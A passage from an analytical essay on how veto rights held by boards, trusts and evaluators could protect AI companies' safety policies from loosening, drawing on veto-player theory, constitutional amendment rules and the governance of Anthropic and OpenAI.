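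Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, showed that one of the model's conditions for a bare majority was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted this and repaired the condition with an extra assumption. The correction doesn't affect a unanimity rule, because under that rule the buyer has to win over everyone.

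The sums in these models are not forecasts. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) argue that even American campaign contributions are mostly a form of political participation, and are too small in total to be purchases of policy. A company is more likely to influence an evaluator with a renewed contract, or a trustee with access and flattery, than with cash. The models also assume that a rival would offer something to keep the policy strict. Without such a rival, the company only has to offer a veto holder enough to make up for how much that holder minds the change, which is nothing if the holder doesn't mind.

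Testa adds that a second chamber may even make capture easier if the two chambers are far apart ideologically, because of the electoral incentives this creates. She cites evidence from several countries that a second chamber does less to limit corruption when the chambers are polarised. Trustees and evaluators don't stand for election, so this mechanism probably doesn't apply to them.

Bodies may respond to an added veto by changing their own rules. Myerson and Diermeier (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, found that a second chamber or a presidential veto can encourage a chamber to create internal veto players or supermajority rules, while a single chamber has reason to hand power to a leader. In their model, a lobby pays chambers to pass a bill, and stricter internal rules raise a chamber's price. If a chamber acting alone raises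 its price from 1 to 2, the lobby must pay twice as much and may give up. If another chamber already charges 3, the same increase raises the total only from 4 to 5. An evaluator's veto might therefore lead a trust to adopt a stricter voting rule, making the policy harder to change than one would expect from the number of vetoes. But the model may not fit Anthropic's trustees, because it assumes legislators who want payments and the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

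A veto holder can also demand payment for agreeing to a change it doesn't oppose, which economists call hold-up. *Economic Analysis of Constitutions* (Myerson, 2000) starts from the Coase theorem, which predicts that unanimous consent leads to efficient decisions if bargaining costs nothing. It then points out that people exaggerate what a change would cost them to get more for their consent. Suppose a revision is worth $10 million to a company and would cost each of three bodies $1 million in extra work. If each claims a cost of $4 million and sticks to it, the demands total $12 million and the revision fails, although everyone could have gained. Trustees without a stake have less to ask for, but an evaluator might want a larger contract and employees might want better pay.

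Hold-up does no harm when it stops a bad change, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a concession compensated the veto holder or corrupted it.

### Dividing the work between regulators

Several veto holders might also make a deal that harms the public. Myerson warns that political leaders who negotiate with each other may agree to tolerate each other's corruption, because the voters it harms are not part of the negotiation. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, give a reason to think that dividing authority can still protect against capture. In their model, regulators are self-interested and may make corrupt deals with the firm they oversee. Dividing tasks and means of monitoring among the regulators reduces each one's discretion, and so may act as a commitment against capture.

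Suppose one evaluator tests an AI company's model for dangerous abilities and also inspects the company's security. If it finds problems in both, it can offer to hide everything in return for a large favour. If two evaluators do the two jobs separately, each can hide only its own findings, and neither knows what the other has discovered. Each has less to offer the company, so it should cost less to reward each evaluator enough to keep it honest. Laffont and Martimort derive their result for corrupt offers that the firm would accept whatever its characteristics. This is a real restriction, because an evaluator that knew exactly how much the company had to hide could tailor its demand.

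This argument supports dividing up knowledge and tasks. It gives much less support to a rule under which a board, a trust and an evaluator each approve or veto a change after reading the same report from management, because management would control their only source of information.

### Shared responsibility

The calculations so far assume that each body reviews revisions just as carefully however many others share the decision. But a body may work less hard if it expects the others to catch its mistakes, because its own work then makes less difference. A sole reviewer might stop 80% of bad revisions. If two other bodies already do the same, only 4% of bad revisions get past both, and a third body stops 80% of that 4%, or 3.2% of the total, which is one twenty-fifth of what the same effort achieves alone.

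*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) acknowledges that reviewers' error rates generally depend on the structure they work in, but leaves this out of its main analysis. It also shows that fixed error rates are consistent with some kinds of rational decision-making. Extra vetoes would still help if each body became moderately less careful. Three bodies that each passed 40% of bad revisions would together pass 6.4%, compared with 20% for one careful body. The three would lose their advantage only if each passed about 58% or more.

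Copying another body's decision is more dangerous than reviewing carelessly. If the trust and the evaluator follow the board, the three bodies approve 20% of bad revisions, the same share as the board alone would. If each body assumes that another has looked closely, every bad revision may pass.

Shared responsibility also makes it harder to hold anyone to account. In an example from Myerson, two rival officials affect a result such as inflation. Voters can see the result but not what each official did. The less powerful official may secretly make the result worse, because voters will mostly blame the more powerful one. Veto holders at an AI company may not be rivals in this way, but the public would still see only that a revision had passed. Publishing each body's vote and reasons would give each its own reputation to protect.

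### When another veto is worth its cost

An added veto is worth having when the harm it prevents by stopping more bad revisions exceeds the benefit lost by stopping more good ones, plus the burden of review and delay. In the example, the third veto lowers the share of bad revisions that pass from 4% to 0.8%, a fall of 3.2 points, and the share of good ones from 81% to about 73%, a fall of 8.1 points. Let R be the harm if all the bad revisions passed, divided by the benefit if all the good ones passed. Ignoring the burden of review and delay, the third veto is worth having if R is greater than 8.1/3.2, or about 2.5.

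More generally, if each body passes a share g of good revisions and b of bad ones, the nth veto pays when

R > (1 − g)/(1 − b) × (g/b)ⁿ⁻¹.

In the example, the threshold is 0.56 for the second veto, 2.5 for the third and 11.4 for the fourth, so each is 4.5 times the last. If one proposal in ten is bad, the second veto is worth having when a bad revision does more than about 5 times as much harm as a good one does good. That ratio must exceed about 23 for the third veto and 103 for the fourth. It might well exceed 103 for dropping a commitment to pause, but it probably wouldn't reach 5 for rewording a definition or moving a reporting date.

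A third veto is harder to justify when the bodies tend to make the same mistakes. If half of each body's mistakes have a common cause, the ratio required for a third veto rises from 23 to about 41, while the ratio for a second stays at about 5. The best candidate for a new veto is therefore a body with its own information and funding, even if it is no more competent than the existing ones. A body that answers to the same people as they do will add little protection and may still cause delay.

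An added veto can make capture easier when time is short. Testa, citing her work with Facchini, reports that more veto players make it harder to pass a law in time, and that legislators short of time are more vulnerable to lobbies. Managers could exploit this by sending a revision to the trust a few days before a planned release. A minimum review period would help, if urgent changes that tighten the policy were exempt.

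A company could also spend the money on improving an existing body. Suppose two bodies hold vetoes, and extra staff cut the share of bad revisions that one of them passes from 20% to 10%. Together the two then pass 2% of bad revisions instead of 4%, and still pass 81% of good ones. A third veto would stop more bad revisions but would block about eight more of every hundred good ones. When one proposal in ten is bad and the two options cost the same, the third veto is better only if the harm from a bad revision is more than about 60 times the benefit of a good one.

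## What two-chamber and federal amendment rules show

Since the eighteenth century, some countries have required several bodies to agree before their constitution can change, and a few have clear records of which body refused a change. These records provide a rough check on the calculations above. However, these bodies represent voters and territories, so only some of the lessons apply to a board or a trust.

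### Five amendment rules

The United States, Australia, Switzerland, Germany and Canada are federations, meaning that their states, provinces or cantons hold powers that the national government cannot remove on its own. All five give these units, or their voters, a separate say over constitutional amendments.

| Country and rule | Who can propose | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Article V | Two thirds of each house of Congress, or a convention that two thirds of the state legislatures request | Legislatures or conventions in three quarters of the states (38 of 50) |
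| Australia, section 128 | An absolute majority of each house of parliament, or of one house twice | A majority of voters nationally, and a majority of voters in at least four of the six states |
| Switzerland | Parliament, or 100,000 citizens by petition | A majority of voters nationally, and a majority of cantons, according to their voters |
| Germany, Article 79 of the Basic Law | The government, members of the Bundestag (lower house), or the Bundesrat (the states' chamber) | Two thirds of the Bundestag's members and two thirds of the Bundesrat's votes |
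| Canada, general formula of 1982 | Either house of parliament, or a provincial legislature | The House of Commons, the Senate (which can only delay), and the legislatures of seven of the ten provinces with at least half the population |

In the United States, Congress stops most proposed constitutional amendments. Its members have introduced more than 11,000, of which Congress has sent 33 to the states, and the states have ratified 27. Congress may have held back others because it expected the states to refuse them. According to Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments*, Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia once calculated that less than 2% of the population could in principle block ratification. Thirteen states can stop an amendment, and the thirteen smallest have under 5% of the population, so a bare majority in each comes to very few people. This is an extreme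 case, because the opponents would have to be concentrated in those states.

The Swiss parliament cannot veto a valid citizens' petition. It can recommend rejection or offer a counter-proposal, but the voters and the cantons decide. In November 2020 a proposal to make companies liable for harm they cause abroad won 50.7% of the national vote but failed because most cantons rejected it.

Germany has amended its constitution more than 60 times since 1949, although each amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The members of the Bundesrat come from the state governments, and the large parties have often held enough seats in both chambers to pass amendments by agreement among themselves. In March 2025, after an election but before the new members took their seats, the outgoing Bundestag loosened the limits on government borrowing because parties outside the deal could have blocked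 it in the new parliament. The sponsors needed the Greens' votes, and the Greens obtained €100 billion for climate spending in return. An AI company could likewise rush through a change to its safety policy before new trustees took office.

Canada's general amending formula has produced a single amendment since 1982, on the rights of Indigenous peoples. A larger package, the Meech Lake Accord, needed approval from all ten provinces and lapsed in 1990 when two had not approved it by the deadline.

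### The second majority in Australia

Australia offers the clearest evidence of what a second veto adds, because officials count the same referendum ballots both nationally and by state. This shows which proposals would have passed if a national majority had been enough.

The Australian Electoral Commission's *Constitutional Referendums* lists the 44 proposals that went to a vote between 1906 and 1999. Thirteen won a national majority, but only eight became law because the other five did not win enough states. A 45th proposal, to create an Indigenous advisory body, lost in every state, according to the commission's *2023 Referendum* (2023).

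| Year | Proposal that won nationally but failed | National vote in favour | States in favour (four needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | Aviation | 53.6% | 2 |
| 1946 | Organised marketing of primary products | 50.6% | 3 |
| 1946 | Industrial employment | 50.3% | 3 |
| 1977 | Simultaneous elections | 62.2% | 3 |
| 1984 | Terms of senators | 50.6% | 2 |

The requirement for a majority of states stopped 38% of the proposals that a national majority had approved. No proposal won four states and lost the national vote, so every result would have been the same if Australia had abolished the national count. The national majority requirement was therefore absorbed, in the sense used earlier. Two bodies with no members in common would probably disagree more often than two counts of the same ballots.

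Requiring a majority of states has a different effect from raising the national threshold. Under a 55% national threshold, the 1977 proposal would have passed, and the 1946 proposal on social services, which carried all six states with 54.4% of the vote, would have failed. A supermajority rule protects any minority that is large enough, whereas requiring a majority of states protects particular minorities that the constitution names.

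The five blocked proposals all affected those minorities. Three would have given the national government more power. The Australian Bureau of Statistics noted that the states already had the powers sought in the two from 1946. The other two proposals concerned elections to the Senate, where each state has equal representation. Repeated votes didn't overcome the smaller states' opposition either. A proposal for simultaneous elections won one state in 1974 and three in 1977, and a similar proposal won only two in 1984.

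Even so, the requirement for a majority of states explains only a small part of why Australia's constitution rarely changes, since 32 of the 45 proposals lost the national vote. Kildea (2025), in *Getting to Yes*, compared this record with referendums on the constitutions of individual Australian states, which need only one majority. Voters approved 9 of those 12 proposals (75%), compared with 18% of the national ones. Without the state-majority requirement, the national approval rate would have been 29%, so the requirement directly accounts for 11 of the 57 percentage points between the state and national rates.

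Kildea attributes much of the rest to politics. State governments mostly held referendums on uncontentious matters. The main opposition party supported 7 of the 12 state proposals but only 11 of the 45 national ones, and no national proposal has passed without that support. The state sample is small, and 8 of the 12 referendums were in New South Wales.

The second veto probably has an indirect effect too. Governments may never propose changes they expect the states to refuse, and a federal constitution gives opponents extra arguments. Two of three state proposals for longer parliamentary terms passed. But when the national government proposed four-year terms in 1988, opponents campaigned on the slogan "No more power to Canberra", and the proposal lost in every state, with 32.9% of the vote.

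Kildea also found that voters in state referendums often knew little about the proposal and approved it anyway, most likely because both main parties had approved it. Such votes add little to the first approval, and the same is true of a trust that copies the board.

The Policymaker's *Fixing Australia's constitutional paralysis* argues for adding a way to amend the constitution without a referendum, closer to the Canadian and Indian systems. The Australian count supports that idea more than it supports simply dropping the requirement for a majority of states, but Canada's record gives little reason to adopt it.

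### When a second chamber improves decisions

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that when a voting rule requires more people to agree, decisions do less harm to those who didn't agree to them, but agreement takes more effort to reach. On their account, a second chamber is worth the extra effort only if it represents people on a different basis from the first.

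In a small example, nine voters stand in a grid of three rows and three columns. Each row elects one member of the first chamber, and each column elects one member of the second. Two voters can win a row and two rows can win the chamber, so a group of four can control the first chamber. There are 27 such groups, but only nine also control the second chamber, because their voters are in the same two columns in both rows. If the rows elected the second chamber as well, all 27 groups would control both, and the second chamber would add another debate but no protection. Much the same is true of a trust and a board when the same people choose both.

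Saul Levmore's *Bicameralism: When Are Two Decisions Better than One?* (1992) is about the power of whoever sets the order of votes. Suppose three equal groups rank three policies. The first group prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A chair who wants C can hold a vote between A and B, which A wins, and then one between A and C, which C wins. With a different order, the chair could have obtained A or B. A second chamber makes this manipulation harder if someone else sets its agenda. This benefit depends on the second chamber having several options to vote on, so trustees who can only accept or reject one finished text from management would get little of it.

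In *Bicameralism* (1997), George Tsebelis and Jeannette Money studied how two chambers bargain when a bill passes back and forth between them. The chamber less harmed by delay gets more of what it wants, so a chamber has some influence even if the other can eventually overrule it. Canada's Senate can hold up a constitutional amendment for 180 days, after which the House of Commons can proceed without it. Anthropic must consult its trust on policy changes but does not have to wait a fixed period for the trust's view. A compulsory wait of, say, 60 days would give the trustees some bargaining power without a veto, provided that delay harmed the company.

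Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that countries are more likely to weaken or abolish a second chamber with a strong veto unless its party make-up consistently resembles that of the first. Denmark and Sweden abolished their second chambers, while Germany and Australia kept theirs. This is a problem for anyone designing a veto, because a body adds protection only if it differs from the others, and that difference gives them a reason to get rid of it.

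The Australian state of Queensland shows one way this can happen. Its upper house repeatedly obstructed Labor governments, and in 1917 voters rejected a proposal to abolish it. Kildea recounts that because members were appointed rather than elected, supporters of abolition could then fill the chamber, which voted to abolish itself in 1922.

### Whether strict rules make change rarer

*The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* describes a ranking that puts all five of the countries above in the same top class for difficulty. Yet Germany has amended its constitution at least 60 times and Australia only eight, which suggests that the formal rule does not determine how often a constitution changes.

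In the influential paper *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), the political scientist Donald Lutz studied the constitutions of the 50 American states and 32 countries. He scored each amendment procedure by the steps and majorities it required, and compared the score with the number of amendments per year. Constitutions with harder procedures were amended less often, and longer constitutions were amended more often.

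In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton (2015) reached a very different result with 790 current and past constitutions. None of the amendment-rule features they tested had a statistically significant effect, and several of the estimated effects were the opposite of what was expected. Amendment culture, their term for shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, was a better predictor. They measured it by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

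That is an odd measure of culture. The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended in its eight years in force, so the United States gets the lowest possible score. Also, if a country kept its old amendment rule when it adopted a new constitution, it would tend to have similar amendment rates under both, and the method would count the rule's effect as an effect of culture.

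Tsebelis (2021) makes a related statistical objection in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*. He argues that including the past rate of amendment in the analysis exaggerates that rate's importance and hides the effect of the rules. He also objects to including dictatorships, whose rulers need not follow the constitution. His study covers 94 democracies and scores each one's rigidity by adding up the majorities that an amendment needs. A simple majority in one body counts as 0.5, a two-thirds majority as 0.67 and a referendum as 0.5.

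A second chamber adds to the score only to the extent that its party make-up differs from the first chamber's. In Germany the two chambers were fairly similar in 2013, with a distance of 0.281 on his measure, so he calculates

2/3 × (1 + 0.281) ≈ 0.85.

A small adjustment brings this to 0.86, close to the average of 0.88 for all 94 countries. On this measure, Germany's constitution is about as hard to amend as most, which fits its record much better than the ranking that put it in the top class. Germany would have scored 1.33 if he had counted the Bundesrat as a wholly separate veto.

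Tsebelis measured a country's amendment rate as the share of its democratic years in which it amended its constitution, which averaged 28%. He found that a country whose constitution was one standard deviation more rigid than another's had an amendment rate about a third of a standard deviation lower (coefficient −0.335). He estimated that also requiring a referendum would reduce an average country from about two amendments in eight years to one. Rigid constitutions rarely changed, while flexible ones varied widely in how often they changed, since a country that can easily amend its constitution may not want to. The pattern was stronger for amendments that experts on each country rated as important.

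This is good evidence that the rules matter in democracies, but rigidity accounts for only about 11% of the variation in amendment rates (the square of the coefficient). The correlation doesn't establish cause either, because countries that value stability may choose stricter rules. Tsebelis (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on constitutional amendment, argues that institutions rather than culture explain amendments where the rule of law prevails. Others give more weight to factors besides the rules. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, point out that measures of rigidity often don't correspond to amendment rates. Mussel argues in a dissertation, *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate*, that the number of veto players depends on the party system as well as the amendment rule, so some constitutions with an apparently high bar are amended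 regularly. Germany's constitution is an example.

Comparing amendment rules is difficult partly because countries tend to use either more bodies or larger majorities. Tsebelis reports that 89% of countries in which a single body approves amendments require at least two thirds of its votes, compared with 52% of those that involve three bodies. Bulgaria requires three quarters of a single chamber, while Australia requires simple majorities in three places. Counting only bodies would therefore make Bulgaria look flexible, and considering only the size of the majority would make Australia look flexible.

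Studying a rule change within one system avoids some of these problems. In 1987 the member states of the European Community stopped deciding many single-market laws by unanimity and began to use a qualified majority, a supermajority with votes weighted by country. Tsebelis notes that hundreds of laws followed and that the single market was complete within five years. But the governments had adopted the new rule because they wanted those laws, so the rule was not the only cause.

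### What a company could copy

A company can easily copy the rule that each body needs its own majority. Suppose it has seven directors and five trustees. If they voted together, the seven directors could loosen the safety policy even if every trustee opposed it. With separate majorities, three trustees can block the change. A company can also have different people choose each body's members. That arrangement needs protection too, because a company that could appoint extra trustees at will could add enough supporters to win the trustees' vote, as Queensland's government did with its upper house.

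The right to propose changes doesn't depend on voters or territory either. Canada's provinces can start an amendment, and Swiss citizens can bring one to a vote against their parliament's wishes. A company could give its trust a similar right.

Requiring a body's agreement is also less effective when the same change can be made without it. In 1986 the French president, François Mitterrand, refused to sign decrees from a government of his political opponents. They passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Italy's constitution allows an amendment to pass either with two thirds of both chambers or with simple majorities and a referendum. In 2016 the prime minister, Matteo Renzi, chose the referendum for a reform that would have weakened the Senate, because two thirds of the senators would never have agreed. Voters rejected the reform, but he had been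 able to choose whose approval to seek. Managers could easily avoid a trust's veto over the safety policy in a similar way if they could make the same change in a separate roadmap or internal standard, or simply by reinterpreting the policy.

Other features have no close equivalent in a company. Canada lets a province opt out of an amendment that reduces its powers, so a province that objects doesn't have to block the others, but a developer can't apply one safety policy to the trust and another to the board. Canada's population requirement and the Swiss and Australian double majorities need a defined public whose members count equally. The people a dangerous model might harm live everywhere, and nobody has a list of them or a way to collect their votes.

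Having its own territory also lets a state or canton exist independently of the national government. Tasmania has its own voters, taxes and government, and section 128, as reproduced in *Responsible government in the Dominions*, protects each state's share of seats unless that state's voters agree to a reduction. A trust is created by documents that the company helped to write, and it may rely on the company for its budget and information. Its trustees can refuse a change, but they have no electorate that would punish the company for overriding them.

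## Whether the board, the trust and the safety committee are separate vetoes

A veto for the trust or the safety committee would add nothing if that body always agreed with the board. This is the absorption rule, which Tsebelis first stated for political parties. If the parties in government also control the second chamber of parliament, that chamber does not count as another veto player.

An absorbed veto can become a separate one without any change in the rules. Merkel (2003), in *Institutions and Reform Policy*, followed Germany's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens from 1998 to 2002. When the coalition took office, states governed by the two parties held 35 of the 69 votes in the Bundesrat, so the Bundesrat's veto added nothing to the parties' own vetoes. The coalition lost this majority in February 1999, after an election in Hesse, and by April 2002 its side had only 16 votes. The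 Bundesrat's legal powers had not changed, but it had become a separate veto because state elections were held at different times from the national election.

### A trust at 42

In the worked example, the board's ideal point was 40 and the trust's was 60. Suppose the trust's is 42 instead. If the policy stands at 70, the board proposes 40, and the trust accepts because 40 is two points from its ideal point, while 70 is 28 points away. The table gives the results for several starting points when the board makes the proposal.

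| Existing policy | Board alone | Board and a trust at 42 | Board and a trust at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| 43 | 40 | 41 | 43 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 70 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

More generally, let the board's ideal point be b and the trust's be t, with the trust stricter. The trust's veto changes the result only if the existing policy is between b and 2t − b, and never by more than t − b. If the existing policy is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the average effect is the area of a triangle with base 2(t − b) and height t − b, divided by the length of the scale:

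(t − b)²/100.

A trust at 60 keeps the policy 4 points stricter on average, compared with 0.04 points for a trust at 42. The trust at 60 is ten times as far from the board, but its effect is a hundred times as large.

If investors pushed the board towards a looser policy, a trust at 42 could still hold the current one in place, provided the trust itself did not move. So whether the same pressure would move both bodies matters more than how close they are in a year without it.

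### What makes two bodies alike

Two bodies' preferences can stay close together because one appoints the other, some people sit on both, or the same person or group chooses the members of each. Both bodies may also gain from the same events, for example because their members own shares in the company. Any of these links could also lead to both bodies being captured by a common cause, which can cancel most of the protection from a third veto, according to the earlier calculations.

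A shared view of competition can have the same effect without any formal link, and this may have happened at Anthropic in February 2026. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, described Silicon Valley as having "echo chambers". She said people there sincerely think their work is for the good of humanity. Such beliefs may matter more than formal links, and they are harder to check than a list of directors.

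### Anthropic's directors and trustees

*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Anthropic became publicly traded on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes two special classes of stock that determine who sits on the board.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the Class T stock, which generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Class T has no vote on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows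 ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Class F lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them left in it for 90 days, while Class T has no expiry date.

The founders' 50.1% gives them no vote on the trust's directors, and shareholders do not vote on the safety policy. The founders influence the policy through the board seats they fill and their jobs at the company. Dario Amodei is CEO and a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board.

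According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats before the listing. Ordinary shareholders had elected the two Amodeis, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the trust, which had filled three of them with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Jay Kreps resigned from the fourth in May, and it was still empty in early October.

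The trust therefore had a right to a board majority but lacked an actual one for much of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces an Anthropic announcement that Narasimhan joined on 14 April, so the trust's four directors seem to have served together for only a few weeks. In February, when the board dropped the commitment to pause, one seat was empty. The trust's directors could at best tie, and the CEO breaks ties, so the trustees' slower way of resisting, through the board, was weaker than their formal rights suggest.

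The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic says they do this "in consultation with Anthropic", which gives the company some influence over a body meant to check it, but not a veto. The current trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and physicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that the fifth seat fell vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

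The clearest separation between the trustees and the founders is financial. Trustees have no stake in the company, while each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of it. Cuéllar's move shows a limit to this separation, because a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company can gain from its goodwill. His move is weak evidence of how he acted as a trustee, but barring trustees from working at the company for a few years after they leave the trust would remove the doubt.

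Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, the trustees may be well placed to notice a conflict of interest but less likely to have their own firm view on, say, a capability threshold. Their ideal point on technical revisions would then be close to the board's, so their veto would add little.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists Narasimhan and Liddell as the committee's members in October. Both hold seats that the trust fills, so giving the committee a veto would probably add little if the trust already had one.

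### OpenAI's two boards and one committee

In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that left its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new for-profit company. The foundation appoints and can replace the company's directors. It also received about 26% of the company's shares so, unlike Anthropic's trust, it has a large financial interest in the business, although the money is for charitable purposes.

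Nine of the OpenAI foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company it controls, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the restructuring. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general required the foundation to add one director with no seat on the company's board, and the foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026 to meet this condition. The other director without a seat on the company's board is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI named the heads of two banks to its "boards", in the plural, in July.

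If all 11 foundation directors vote, the two who are not on the company's board can change the result only when the other nine split five to four. Requiring both boards to consent would therefore come close to asking the same people twice. OpenAI can reply that directors have different duties on each board. Under its terms with Delaware's attorney general, the company's directors may not weigh shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security matters. That restriction may help a little, but a director who has just voted for a revision on one board is unlikely to reject it on the other.

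The Safety and Security Committee has a better claim to be separate, because it is smaller and both of the separate directors serve on it. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Outsiders usually lack this kind of evidence of what a member wants before any particular revision is proposed.

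One strict member may not move a committee far. Suppose four members have ideal points of 38, 40, 42 and 45, and a fifth joins at 80. Under majority voting, the median member decides, and that member is at 42, so the committee's position is very close to that of a board at 40. The new member can still persuade the others or resign publicly.

Under the terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware, the safety committee can require safeguards on a model, up to halting its release. This veto does not cover the wording of the safety policy, and the committee is still part of a board on which nine of the 11 members are also directors of the company.

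### Whether electing the board replaces a veto

One could argue that if Anthropic's trust chooses most of the directors, it doesn't need its own veto over the policy. The directors it elects should want roughly what it wants, so the board's consent would already cover the trust's. Anthropic meant the arrangement to work this way. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explained that its legal form allowed directors to weigh the public interest but did not make them accountable to anyone for doing so, and that it had designed the trust to provide that accountability.

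Electing directors also gives the trust broader power than a veto would. A veto can only preserve the existing policy, while a board that shares the trust's views can appoint a CEO who will propose a stricter one and can supervise how managers interpret the policy.

But the argument depends on all of the trust's directors voting with the trust. Suppose the three directors elected by the founders want to loosen the policy and the trust objects. Each of the trust's four directors agrees with the objection with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The board rejects the change only if all four vote against it, and the probability of that is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In the other 34% of cases, the board approves a loosening that the trust would have blocked if it had a right of consent.

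Directors have good reasons to disagree with the people who elected them. They owe their duties to the corporation, and Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company's conduct affects, and the company's public purpose. They also hear from managers far more often than from trustees.

The trust could remove a director who voted for a change it opposed, but by then the policy would have changed. Restoring the old text would take a new revision, which managers would have to propose. The new board majority might have to threaten to fire the CEO to get that proposal.

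OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests how much resistance a board can face when it changes who runs the company. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), and the board took him back four days later. Stokel-Walker notes that most of the directors who had removed him then left. Refusing to approve one revision of a safety policy is a much smaller step, so trustees might be more willing to take it. Employees and investors could still pressure trustees who refused, but they would have less reason to.

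Sources disagree about what Anthropic's trust can already block. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. According to loops' account of the company's charter, the trust is entitled only to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Popular AI reports that the registration statement denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Except for risk reports that rely on comparison with rivals, the trust seems to act mainly through the directors it elects.

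Giving the trust a right of consent over the policy would therefore add some protection at Anthropic, mostly when the trust's own directors disagree with it or one of their seats is empty. It would add much less if the trustees came to share management's view of what competition requires, and the appointment rules don't prevent that.

### What research on independent directors has found

Stock exchanges usually call a director independent if they are not an employee and have no significant business or family tie to the company. Economists have tested whether such directors behave differently, mostly by checking whether boards dismiss CEOs after poor results.

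Guo and Masulis (2015), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, studied the effects of rules that the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq adopted in 2003. Companies that had to add independent directors, or make their nominating committee fully independent, became more willing to dismiss a CEO for poor performance, compared with companies that already complied. A fully independent nominating committee made a difference even where most of the board was already independent. This is fairly strong evidence that formal independence can matter, because the exchanges imposed the change.

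Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from its rule on nominating committees because it treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", since the trust controls most of the board seats. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trust still elects its own directors, so the exemption probably matters less than it would at an ordinary company.

*It Pays to Have Friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) found that 87% of boards at large American companies were independent by the usual definition, but only 62% were when it also counted social ties to the CEO, such as a shared university or home region. Boards that passed both tests paid their CEOs less and linked both pay and dismissal more closely to performance.

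*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured the share of directors who had joined after the CEO took office. As this share rose, CEOs became less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance, and their pay went up. The share of directors who were both independent and appointed before the CEO predicted a board's vigilance better than the share who were formally independent.

By that measure, all of Anthropic's outside directors are co-opted, because Dario Amodei has been CEO since the company began. But the measure is a proxy for the CEO's influence over appointments, which election by a trust should reduce. The size of the reduction depends on what "in consultation with Anthropic" means when trustees choose their successors.

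All of these studies are about discipline for poor financial results. They support the idea that how directors are appointed affects how closely they watch a CEO, but they don't show that independent directors would defend a safety rule that costs the company money. A director who is independent of management may be closer to shareholders, who may want a looser safety policy than management does.

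Boards rarely publish their votes, so direct evidence on them is scarcer. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, obtained the minutes of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake. The boards disagreed with the CEO only 2.5% of the time, and on 99% of issues they considered just one option. But they asked for further information on 8% of issues and took an initiative of their own on about as many. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or did not vote with the CEO.

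Chinese listed companies must disclose when independent directors dissent. Ma and Khanna (2016), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that dissent was associated with a break in the tie between the director and the board chair who had appointed them, and that it tended to come in the last 60 days before one of the two left. Directors seem to have held back while they still had a relationship to protect, as one would expect if appointment makes bodies alike.

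### Tests of separateness

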